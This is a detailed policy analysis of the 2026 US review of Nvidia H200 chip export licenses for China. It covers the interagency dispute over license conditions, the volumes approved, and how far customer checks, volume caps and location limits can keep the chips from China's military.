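State's chances in the two higher bodies depend on Defense and Energy. Clinton's order originally gave the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency a fifth vote in each body, but the State Department absorbed that agency in 1999. That leaves four departments voting, so State and Commerce each need two allies for a majority. Commerce is therefore weaker there than in the Operating Committee, where its appointee decides alone. Neither Clinton's original order nor the regulation provides for a tie.

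Appeals can delay a license for only a limited time, at most 37 days from the Operating Committee chair's decision to the last appeal, plus however long the president needs. State would then have been asking Trump to block sales he had announced on social media. Negotiation over conditions has no fixed time limit, and State could pursue it without opposing the president's policy, because the same announcement had promised conditions to protect national security. State therefore probably found it more attractive to seek conditions than denial.

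Even if State had won a denial, negotiations might have continued. When BIS intends to deny a license, it must notify the exporter of its reasons, as far as national security allows, and of the changes that would make it reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond, and BIS can pause its deadlines while it negotiates changes with the exporter and gets the foreign customer's agreement. If BIS does not reverse its decision, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the exporter then has 45 days to appeal.

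Conditions matter because they limit what the license allows. Nvidia would have to tell its customer which conditions apply to that customer. BIS can also revoke a license without notice, and a license obtained through a false or misleading statement is void from the day BIS issued it. An exporter that describes a customer's KYC procedures in detail therefore takes on some legal risk, even before State adds any requirements.

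The size of a sale is also negotiable. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent by 11 May 2026. That is about a sixth of the 445,000 that Nvidia had requested in December. The approval may have come from a different application, but the gap shows that a license can cover far fewer chips than the exporter first wanted.

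Some evidence also suggests that Commerce has overridden other departments. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. According to Stanciuc's (2026) *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, two of them said that he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

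Even if the sources are right, Kessler may not have broken the rules. The Operating Committee's chair may have sided with Commerce, and the objecting department may then have let its five-day deadline pass. BIS would have broken the rules if it had issued a license over a valid and timely objection without taking the case to the committee. The claim comes from two anonymous people and concerns the months before November, so it is weak evidence about what happened in February, when State was still holding out for stricter terms.

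## What the State Department asked for and how Nvidia responded

The State Department wanted license conditions that would make it harder for China to use the H200 against the United States. Neither State nor Commerce appears to have published the wording State asked for. Public information about the dispute comes mainly from two news reports citing unnamed people, a statement by Nvidia, and testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, all between 3 and 10 February 2026. These accounts seem at first to conflict about who was holding up the sales.

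### The Financial Times report

Michael Acton, Zijing Wu and a colleague first reported the story in the Financial Times on 3 February, citing people familiar with the discussions. According to Tanna and Mishra's (2026) Reuters summary, *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*, Commerce had completed its analysis while State was pushing for tougher restrictions. Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether they would get licenses, and on what conditions.

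Reuters' summary gives State's aim but not the conditions it asked for. Smaller orders, fewer eligible customers, stricter checks on cloud users and inspections of data centers could all have served that aim. The summary also names no official or bureau at State and omits the positions of the departments of Defense and Energy. Those positions mattered because State needed both departments to outvote Commerce on appeal.

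Reuters could not immediately verify the report. That is weak evidence against it, because Reuters' summary, *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* (2026), is timestamped 9:24 p.m., and neither Nvidia nor the State Department had answered questions sent outside business hours.

It is unclear what the newspaper's sources meant by saying that Commerce had finished its analysis. If they meant the analysis BIS sends with each referral, Commerce had finished it almost seven weeks earlier, since BIS had referred the first H200 applications by 18 December. They may instead have meant that Commerce had settled on the terms it wanted, which would make the disagreement with State more recent.

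The State Department had been reviewing applications since December. It pushed for tougher terms, which is different from blocking a license, and it had no power to block one alone. The headline on Tanna and Mishra's republished article goes further than their text by saying that State was holding up the sales, and an introduction above the article describes the department as stepping in to do so.

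The claim about orders also seems to conflict with a late-December Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Digital Watch's *US security process delays Nvidia chip sales* describes the companies as delaying new orders, which would leave the earlier ones in place. Alternatively, the December figure may have included requests that customers could still withdraw. Digital Watch adds that the uncertainty affected production planning across Nvidia's supply chain. Nvidia had to decide how much manufacturing capacity to reserve for a chip it might not be able to sell.

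### The ByteDance license

Less than 19 hours after its summary, Reuters published its own reporting, which described a different obstacle. *Exclusive-Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the administration was willing to let ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, buy H200s. The government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve the license. But Nvidia had not accepted the Know Your Customer (KYC) requirement "as now drafted", among other conditions. The requirement was meant to keep China's military from getting the chips.

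The details about ByteDance all come from one unnamed person. That person and two others told Freifeld that Nvidia was negotiating the terms of its licenses for Chinese customers more broadly, so there is stronger evidence for a negotiation than for a dispute over any particular term. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) repeated the story within hours, but it relies on Freifeld's article and adds no confirmation.

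Freifeld's article also does not mention the State Department. It refers to the government as a whole, so it supports the Financial Times's report that the license conditions were unsettled, but not its account of who wanted them.

Two weeks before 4 February was 21 January, six days after the new rule took effect. The other departments' recommendations on applications that BIS referred on 18 December had been due on 17 January. The ByteDance application may therefore have been in the December batch, which would have given the departments time to recommend approval with conditions and the government time to take those conditions to Nvidia. An application filed on 15 January would have had to pass the whole review in under a week. BIS can move that fast, since the deadlines are only maximums, and "about two weeks" could be off by several days. But a December application fits the dates more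 easily.

The government's message was an offer, and Nvidia had to accept its terms before it had a usable license. The review period could pause while the two sides negotiated.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia described itself to Reuters as an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply with the restrictions. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own," a spokesperson said.

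This is partly right, because a KYC condition would mostly regulate ByteDance's conduct. ByteDance would have to check who was using its computers, keep barred users out and produce the records, and Nvidia could not promise any of this without ByteDance's agreement. But Nvidia, as the applicant, chose which customers to apply for and would answer to BIS for what it certified about them. The statement leaves open whether Nvidia had put the draft to ByteDance and whether ByteDance had refused it. Freifeld could not immediately reach ByteDance for comment.

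The Financial Times report and Nvidia's account together suggest how the talks could have stalled. Customers would not order until they knew the conditions, and Nvidia would not accept conditions without its customers' agreement. The government could end the deadlock by declaring its terms final, but that risked preventing any sales.

Nvidia also denied that the customer checks were the problem. "Although KYC is important, KYC is not the issue," the spokesperson said. This seems to contradict Freifeld's source, but both could be right. Nvidia may have accepted such checks in principle but objected to the draft, or it may have objected mainly to another condition, such as a limit on quantity. Nvidia also had good reason to say the dispute was about something else, because a company that seemed to resist checks against the Chinese military would have been easy to criticize in Congress. For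 the same reason, someone who wanted stricter terms had just as much incentive to say the checks were the problem. Freifeld does not disclose which side the source was on.

The spokesperson also said that conditions had to be "commercially practical", or the market would keep moving to foreign suppliers. Nvidia did not specify which conditions failed this test, but some based on the January rule might. A cloud company has to list its intended remote users in China before it gets the chips, and if a license fixed that list, the company might need permission each time it took on a new customer. A tight limit on quantity could rule out a large data center, however good the customer's checks were.

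A drop in sales does not show that a condition is badly designed, because any condition that works will make the chips less attractive to some buyers, including the ones the government wants to exclude. To support its argument, Nvidia would have needed to show that the terms also put off ordinary commercial customers, and its public statement contains no evidence of that.

### Lutnick's testimony

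At a hearing on 10 February, Lutnick testified that Commerce had worked out the "very detailed" license terms with the State Department. He added that Nvidia "must live with" them (Alper and Lawder, 2026, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*).

This is the best evidence that State helped shape the conditions, because it comes from the head of the department on the other side of the reported disagreement. It also suggests that the terms went well beyond the January rule, which is not very detailed on KYC and requires only a description of the customer's procedures.

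Lutnick deferred to Trump when asked whether he trusted the Chinese to keep to restrictions on the chips' use, and again on the decision to allow the sales. He said relations with China were a matter for Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and that at Commerce "we follow their lead."

Formally, Lutnick did not have to follow Rubio, because a Commerce appointee decides disputes in the Operating Committee. Lutnick's answer may have been partly a way to avoid defending an unpopular policy. But if he meant it, State had more influence over the licenses than its single vote would suggest, and Commerce was unlikely to overrule State in February.

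Alper and Lawder trace the permission for the sales to a trade truce that Trump and President Xi Jinping reached in South Korea in October 2025. In that truce, the United States also agreed to postpone for a year a rule that would have barred shipments of American technology to thousands of Chinese companies. Lutnick brought up China's use of critical minerals, rare earths and magnets as a weapon, and said it was for the president to resolve. Refusing the H200 outright could have upset the truce. Strict conditions were less likely to, which may be another reason State chose to fight over the terms.

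Lutnick's apparent ultimatum may also have been a negotiating move. Six days earlier, Freifeld's source had described the KYC requirement in a way that suggested the draft could still change. Companies know that once a cabinet secretary has testified that they must live with certain terms, the government can't soften those terms without embarrassment.

### How the accounts fit together

The events happened in a different order from the news reports about them. Someone reading the reports in order of publication might conclude that State held up the licenses until early February and Nvidia did so afterwards.

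| Date (2026) | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 21 January | The government tells Nvidia it will approve the ByteDance license | One unnamed person, in Freifeld |
| Late January | Huang says the license is being finalized | On the record, in Tanna and Mishra |
| 3 February | State is pushing for tougher restrictions | Unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
| 4 February | Nvidia has not accepted the conditions for ByteDance | One unnamed person, in Freifeld |
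| 10 February | Lutnick says Commerce and State have worked out the terms | On the record, in Alper and Lawder |
| 24 February | Nvidia has still sold no H200s to China | Testimony, in Bloomberg Government |

The offer on ByteDance came almost two weeks before the Financial Times reported that the State Department was still pressing for tougher conditions. If both reports are accurate, the department cannot have been blocking every license until February.

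One possible explanation is that the reports describe different applications. The government might have settled on terms for ByteDance while State was still arguing about other customers. The departments' recommendations on Nvidia's December application to sell to Tencent, for example, were not due until 27 January. Tencent was also arguably the harder case, because the Defense Department had listed it as a Chinese military company.

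Alternatively, the reports may describe one negotiation from two sides. In that case, State wanted strict terms, the government put them to Nvidia, Nvidia objected, and State then resisted any softening or asked for more. Officials would have seen this as an argument with State, and people close to the company would have seen it as an argument with the government. Lutnick's testimony gives this reading some support, because he spoke as if one set of license terms applied to all customers. If so, State's demands would have affected ByteDance's license as well.

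The dates best fit a delay caused first by State and then by the negotiations with Nvidia, with the change coming earlier than the news reports suggest. For ByteDance's license, the change had probably come by about 21 January. Huang's remark about finalizing the license fits this, although a chief executive has reason to sound optimistic. For the other applications, it had probably come by 10 February, when Lutnick described the terms as already worked out. For up to three weeks between those dates, State could have been pressing for tougher terms on the other licenses while Nvidia was resisting the terms of ByteDance's.

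State's actions on 3 February are the least certain part of this account. The newspaper's sources may have been describing a disagreement that was already ending, or State may have reopened terms it had accepted in January. The dates of each department's recommendations would help settle this, as would a record of whether any application went to the Operating Committee.

It is also hard to say whether State or Nvidia was responsible for a delay over conditions. Nvidia was holding up its own license if State's terms were reasonable, but State was responsible if the terms conflicted with commercial needs that Nvidia could not change. There is little public evidence of how demanding the terms were.

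### AMD's wait

The same rule covered AMD's MI325X, which the Federal Register (2026) names alongside the H200 as an example of a qualifying chip. Freifeld's sources expected the government to let both Nvidia and AMD sell once it had dealt with the national security concerns, so AMD was also still waiting on 4 February.

This is weak evidence against blaming the whole delay on Nvidia. If Nvidia's objections had been the only obstacle, a rival willing to accept the terms could have received licenses first. But the government may have wanted to settle standard conditions with the largest supplier before issuing any licenses. Or AMD may have applied later, or had objections of its own that it kept private. In its public comments on the subject, such as the one in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), AMD says only that it complies with export law.

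By 11 May, BIS had licensed the sale of 75,000 AMD chips to each of four Chinese customers, according to EconoTimes. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* recounts that Reuters reported further approvals of Nvidia and AMD chips in July for three companies, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE.

### What is known of the conditions

The wording of the KYC requirement that Nvidia resisted is still unknown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the same month, describes the licenses as requiring companies to identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and re-export, and block unauthorized remote users. The draft probably covered the same subjects. But Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China when the institute wrote this, and the description may be based only on the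 January rule.

Lutnick called the terms very detailed, so they must also have settled some of what the rule leaves open, such as which documents a customer has to request from its users.

There is better evidence about quantity. Bloomberg reported in early March that officials had discussed a limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company, including AMD's. The records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November show what BIS had approved by 11 May. EconoTimes lists these approvals:

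| Customer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed | 75,000 |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed | 4,000 |

Seven of these nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, and none is larger. Nvidia had asked in December to sell Tencent 445,000, so 75,000 is unlikely to be the number the customers wanted. BIS very probably applied some version of the limit.

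But it was looser than the one Bloomberg described. ByteDance and Tencent each received 150,000 chips, because BIS approved 75,000 from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. In both cases the AMD chips went to a wholly owned subsidiary. Officials either counted Nvidia's and AMD's chips separately or treated a subsidiary as a different company.

Counting chips instead of computing power also favors AMD's customers. An MI325X has a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,800, against 15,832 for the H200, so 75,000 MI325Xs provide 31% more computing power than 75,000 H200s. ByteDance's two approvals, for 75,000 of each chip, total about 2.75 billion TPP. That is equivalent to about 173,500 H200s, or 2.3 times what a company-wide limit of 75,000 H200s would have allowed.

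In all, BIS approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that the two companies had requested. Nvidia described its own approvals in November as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes", so it did eventually accept terms it considered strict, though not necessarily the ones it had rejected in February. State's draft may have survived intact, or Nvidia may have won changes to it. Nothing in the records connects the limit on quantity to State, and Commerce or the White House could equally have wanted it.

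The licenses allowed sales to companies that the Defense Department links to the Chinese military. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on its 2026 list, and their approvals total 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". But Bloomberg Law reported, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) recounts, that the Defense Department added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Tencent was on an earlier version, so McGuire's objection is strongest in its case. State may have tried and failed to exclude Tencent, or it may have accepted the sale in return for conditions.

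The licenses also involved middlemen, whose customers someone has to check. In May, the computer maker Lenovo confirmed to Reuters that it was one of several companies approved to sell H200s in China under Nvidia's license, according to The Standard. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the House committee's chairman, Brian Mast, has called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times found in November that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Neither firm replied to CNBC's request for comment. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low".

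Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales through either firm, and the February reports do not link the State Department's demands to them. But the two firms show why a reviewer might have wanted more information than the applicant's own description of its customers.

It is also unclear which part of the State Department led the effort. BIS has sometimes disclosed which agencies were behind a rule. When it restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, it announced that the Treasury Department and the White House National Security Council had written the rule. For the H200 conditions, the only comparable statement came from Lutnick, who mentioned the State Department but no bureau or official within it. A BIS spokesperson later told CNBC, according to Inquisitr, that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". That statement did not clarify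 the positions of the Defense and Energy departments, which were already unclear in February.

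## Whether such conditions can keep the chips from China's military

License conditions can make it harder for China's military to use H200s, but they cannot reliably prevent all military use. The US government can count and test the chips before they leave the United States. Once the chips are in a Chinese data center, the US government depends on the customer's records and on inspections that Beijing can refuse.

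The government also loses leverage once an H200 is exported, because it cannot recall the chip from China. BIS can still revoke the license, refuse the customer's next order, put the customer on the Entity List or penalize Nvidia. These threats work best on a customer still waiting for chips, so a license that releases chips in small batches is easier to enforce than one that releases them all at once.

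The Institute for Security and Technology warned in February 2026 that verifying how the chips are used inside China would be "structurally very difficult". Buyers can redirect chips after import, and shell companies can hide the real user. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, companies and universities share technology with the armed forces, so a single customer may do both civilian and military work.

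The licenses eventually required inspections, which the January rule does not. Kessler told a congressional hearing on 14 July that Chinese buyers had to agree to them to buy the chips, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. He also testified that BIS had screened the buyers and refused some orders, but he did not say whether any inspection had taken place. American officials have no authority to enter a Chinese data center, so the inspections can happen only if Beijing allows them.

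### Checks on cloud customers and remote access

Under a know-your-customer (KYC) condition, a cloud company that rents out H200s might have to collect registration documents, identify each customer's owners, check the names against the Entity List and keep records of use. The limit on remote access then requires the company to refuse any barred user it finds.

An American inspector could compare these records with the company's bills. Cloud companies already measure how much each customer uses, and they can cut a customer off immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that rented computing can therefore look easier to trace than exported chips. But the inspector would still need the records, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without Beijing's approval.

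The checks fail if a customer hides who it is. A military laboratory could rent access through a company with no visible link to it, or buy access from another customer. Ownership can be hard to see even in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both companies have Chinese owners. Their purchases were unrelated to the H200 licenses, but a Chinese cloud company would have even less reason to search carefully for users that only Washington wants to exclude.

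Checking every customer thoroughly is expensive, so some proposals for regulating cloud computing would reserve the closest scrutiny for large rentals. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group pointed out that a user can evade such a threshold by splitting up the work. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, ten front companies could rent 100 each, and regulators would have to lower it to 100 to notice any of them. The members added that to link the ten accounts, cloud companies would have to monitor things like payments and access times, which would somewhat reduce ordinary users' privacy.

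Military-linked research may not need many chips. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two contracts that Northwestern Polytechnical University awarded in January 2026. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan and gave its cybersecurity school seven months' access to servers with eight H200s apiece. A threshold meant to catch the training of a leading AI model would miss rentals of this size. To keep the chips from the military, the license has to require identity checks on small customers too.

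Even if checks on who uses the chips were perfect, China's military could still run a model that a company had trained on H200s and published.

### Bans on military users

A ban on military users requires the exporter to check each party against the Entity List and ask how that party will use the chips. BIS can then compare the answers with intelligence and public records. It can do some of this without Beijing's help because Chinese public institutions publish many of their purchases.

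Reuters used those publications for its report on Northwestern Polytechnical. Its reporters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips through Chinese suppliers. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s for its management school from the reseller Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. Beihang University, which does research for military aviation, bought four older A800 chips in April, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), a longer version of the same report.

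The records contain little about where the chips came from, so they do not show that anyone diverted chips that BIS had licensed. The January rental contracts cannot have involved licensed H200s, because Nvidia had still sold none to China on 24 February. For the October purchase, the university paid the equivalent of $123,000, or $61,500 per chip, more than twice the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were reportedly quoted for an H200. That price suggests an unofficial seller, unless it included other equipment. But a diverted licensed chip would sell for as much as a smuggled one, so the price does not show whether the chips had been licensed.

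A ban can also miss an unlisted company that belongs to a listed one. The United States put the Chinese server maker Inspur on the Entity List in 2023. Inspur's California business then changed its name to Aivres and kept the same offices and staff, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarizes a September investigation by The New York Times. The newspaper analyzed trade records with the data company ImportGenius and found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of servers with Blackwell chips.

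Aivres sent the equipment to Southeast Asia. IANS writes that it then went to China, while Asia Times writes that Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers, which they could have done remotely. Aivres was not on the Entity List, so an exporter that only checked names against it would have found no match.

### Limits on volume

The number of chips sold is the easiest thing for the US government to control, because officials can count the chips as they pass through the United States. A limit on that number therefore works even if Beijing refuses every inspection.

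A cap of 75,000 H200s per customer limits how much computing power China gets, but not who uses it. Diverting 16 chips, enough for two servers, would take only about 0.02% of a customer's allowance. Diverting 20,000 to a military project would be much harder to hide, because that is more than a quarter of the allowance and an inspector would notice the empty racks. The cap therefore protects better against a large military AI project than against small research jobs.

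A company could get around its limit by ordering through subsidiaries or firms it secretly controls. To enforce a per-buyer limit, BIS has to know who owns the buyers, just as it does to enforce a ban on military users.

### Limits on location

A license can also name the data center where the chips must stay. An inspector would compare the serial numbers in the racks with the shipping list, and would have to return because the customer could move the chips after the first visit.

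Software can do part of this work remotely. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a computer whose location is known. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the response arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometers from that computer (200 × 5 ÷ 2, since the signal travels there and back).

Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but in February it appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Early demonstrations of location checks were accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to catch a chip licensed for Singapore but running in Beijing. Enforcing an H200 license for a Chinese customer would require distinguishing a commercial data center in Beijing from a military one across the city, and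 the checks are not precise enough for that. The institute's working group saw location checks mainly as a way to decide where to look more closely, for example when a chip stops responding.

Beijing seems to have imposed its own location limit. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that companies had to keep most of their US-licensed H200s outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, even as Beijing was loosening its block on imports. Beijing probably wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips. Signal timing would do little to enforce such a limit, because Hong Kong borders the mainland city of Shenzhen.

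### The case for tougher conditions

The State Department deals with weapons proliferation and regional military balances, so it has good reason to ask what a Chinese customer does for the armed forces. Commerce also promotes American exports. McGuire doubts that the reviewing departments could vouch for the sales, which is a reason to ask for more than a customer's own description of its checks.

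Expertise about China's military helps most in deciding which customers to approve. State may know that a university designs missiles, or that a cloud company works for the navy, and can oppose the license. Once BIS has approved a customer, that expertise is little help in finding out who is logged in to the customer's computers.

Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, raised a more basic problem in a letter to Lutnick that his office released on 5 May. He wrote that selling the chips to any company in China is a serious risk because the Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army have so much control over private companies (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026)). If he is right, a know-your-customer (KYC) condition relies on a Chinese company to turn away its own country's army.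 Tencent, for example, could hardly refuse an army request for computing power, and it would have strong reason to keep the request out of its records.

Defenders of the sales can reply that Beijing's power over a company is not evidence of how the company uses its chips. ByteDance and Tencent need enormous amounts of computing power for their own products, and Beijing wants them to compete with American companies. That is a good reason to expect them to use most licensed chips commercially, but it gives less assurance about the small number that a military laboratory might want.

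FDD argues that even limited sales are dangerous because the H200 is far more advanced than any competing Chinese chip. In its view, the sales ease a chip shortage at China's leading technology companies until Chinese chips can replace American ones. It also warns that China's military may use the chips directly, but gives no example of the military obtaining a licensed chip.

The argument about relieving a shortage is stronger because it holds even if every customer obeys its license. When ByteDance fills a data center with H200s, it needs fewer chips from Huawei, and Huawei can sell those to the military instead. Customer checks can't prevent this, but a volume limit can reduce it. The effect is small as long as sales are small, and Kessler testified in July that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licenses.

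### The case against them

In February, Nvidia objected mainly that impractical terms would send customers to foreign suppliers. Chinese chips have improved since then. In November, the Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX published benchmarks in which its new Tiangai 300 beat the H200 at some inference tasks, including work with very long texts (DIGITIMES, *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests*, 2026).

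These are the company's own results on selected tasks, and they do not measure how many chips it can make. Supply was the bigger obstacle for Chinese customers in February. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered several times as many chips from Nvidia as China was likely to make in 2026, so a company that rejected Nvidia's terms could not simply have bought the same computing power from Chinese chipmakers.

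The Institute for Security and Technology nevertheless offers some support for Nvidia's position, arguing that closer monitoring raises fears of American spying and gives China another reason to rely on its own chips. Strict controls could thus lose their leverage sooner, because that leverage comes from Chinese companies' dependence on American technology.

But relaxing the conditions might not have produced many more sales, because Beijing was limiting imports for its own reasons. The institute cites reports that China tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes the government as letting a few important AI developers buy H200s while it pushed for self-sufficiency. Nvidia's argument would be more convincing if customers who had Beijing's permission still turned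 down the American terms.

Nvidia also argues that China's military is unlikely to buy its chips. "It makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology," its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times in November, as quoted in Times of AI's *U.S. Cleared Nvidia H200s for Chinese Firms With Empty Offices* (2026). An army preparing for a possible war with the United States would be unwise to rely on chips whose supply Washington could cut off.

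The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of Chinese partners with a database of government procurement records and found that parts of China's defense sector were still interested in buying products containing Nvidia technology. The records identify winning bidders but do not show whether the products were delivered. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former technology adviser at the State Department's China office, told the publication that Nvidia "should be doing more due diligence".

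Rizzo's argument and the procurement records are compatible if the military avoids American chips in weapons but its researchers use them in laboratories. Relying on an American part in a missile would be a serious weakness in wartime, while losing the supply of chips for simulations would only delay the work. License conditions would have to catch this laboratory use. In April, for example, Northwestern Polytechnical bought computing services on at least 24 Nvidia A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations, according to AsiaOne.

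Kessler argued that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) likewise described the policy as a way to keep American technology the world standard. The sales would do this through software, because programmers who write for Nvidia's chips have to rework their programs to use another company's. A customer that buys H200s now is therefore more likely to buy Nvidia chips later.

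The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that this will work in China, because the sales do not appear to be changing Beijing's plan to build its own chips and software. It expects Chinese companies to use H200s as a stopgap. Kessler's argument is also a weak objection to tougher conditions, since he defended selling "under controlled conditions". His argument counts against a condition only if that condition would reduce sales enough to make Chinese programmers switch.

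### The case for refusing all sales

The arguments from Coons and FDD support refusing the licenses, which goes further than the conditions State was asking for. If the Chinese Communist Party can override any promise a customer makes, and if even customers who comply free up Chinese-made chips for the military, tougher conditions solve neither problem.

Refusing licenses would not keep H200s out of China. In December 2025, FDD notes, the Justice Department arrested two men over a Houston-based ring that had allegedly smuggled H200s and other chips there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That is about a million chips if each takes about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned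 Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a sanctioned institution that still obtains them.

Licensed sales do not replace the smuggling that matters most here, because barred users cannot get licensed chips and still have the same reason to buy smuggled ones. Licensing might even make smuggled chips cheaper for them, if companies like ByteDance stopped competing for the same supply. Supporters of licensing can still point out that BIS has at least some chance of inspecting a licensed chip and almost none of inspecting a smuggled one.

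The choice between refusing licenses and granting them on strict conditions depends on the danger to be prevented. Refusing them is clearly better for limiting China's total computing power, since hundreds of thousands of licensed chips would add a great deal to it. Refusal has less of an advantage in preventing direct military use, because military-linked researchers seem to need few chips and were already getting H200s before Nvidia had sold any under license.

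### What reporters found at approved companies

All of these conditions depend on BIS knowing whom it is dealing with. The New York Times looked for two of the companies that BIS had approved to handle H200s and found no visible sign of either at its listed address.

In September 2026, the newspaper reported that an office of the first company, Maginfra, appeared unused. Analysts linked Maginfra to Inspur, the server maker on the Entity List. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the newspaper's findings, reports that the two companies shared patents and staff.

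The November report, by Ana Swanson, Kalley Huang and Keith Bradsher, concerned New Matrix, a 17-month-old company. According to The Business Times' reprint, *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), the Commerce Department had approved New Matrix to assemble Nvidia's chips into AI servers. At the company's listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, the reporters found an empty, unfinished space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building's directory, and a receptionist and a manager at the nearby property office had no record of it.

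The reporters also found two of New Matrix's main owners in the Chinese corporate records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States had put on the Entity List in 2024, and to its founder, Li Bin. Two analysts who examined the records believed that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. The company did not respond to the newspaper.

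People familiar with the approvals told reporters that about two dozen Chinese firms could buy or handle H200s. Some others also had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, according to Times of AI.

A BIS spokesman answered that the bureau carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Those figures are relevant to whether BIS punishes violations, but they do not explain how New Matrix passed the bureau's review.

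None of this shows that H200s reached China's military. The reporters found missing offices and suspicious connections, but did not trace any chips from these companies to a military user. The missing offices may have innocent explanations, since a company can register at one address and work at another, and a new firm may not have moved in yet. A tie between owners is also weaker than control. A rule that Washington suspended as part of its 2025 trade truce with Beijing would have treated companies at least half owned by listed firms as listed too, but the reported links do not establish that Wise Road owned that much of New Matrix.

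The findings are still good evidence of weak vetting, because visiting an address is one of the simplest checks. BIS could have asked for a visit before approving the license. Either it did not, or the visit did not reveal what the reporters found, or officials had an explanation they have not made public. If Kessler did press staff to speed up approvals, as The Information reported, they may have had less time for such checks.

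The gap is more serious because assemblers have the chips before they reach the data center, while the KYC procedures in the January rule are those of the final customer. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, worried that chips meant for assembly into servers could end up in prohibited networks, according to HardverFokusz.hu. A license could reduce that risk by requiring the assembler to account for every chip by serial number and the final customer to confirm that the same chips arrived. BIS would still have to make sure that the same people did not control both companies.

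## How long the review held up the licenses

The negotiation over license conditions probably delayed Nvidia's first H200 licenses for China by two to eight weeks. It is unclear how much of that delay the State Department's push caused. The review accounts for a much smaller share of the wait for the chips. Chinese companies received almost none for months after the U.S. issued the licenses, mainly because Beijing restricted imports.

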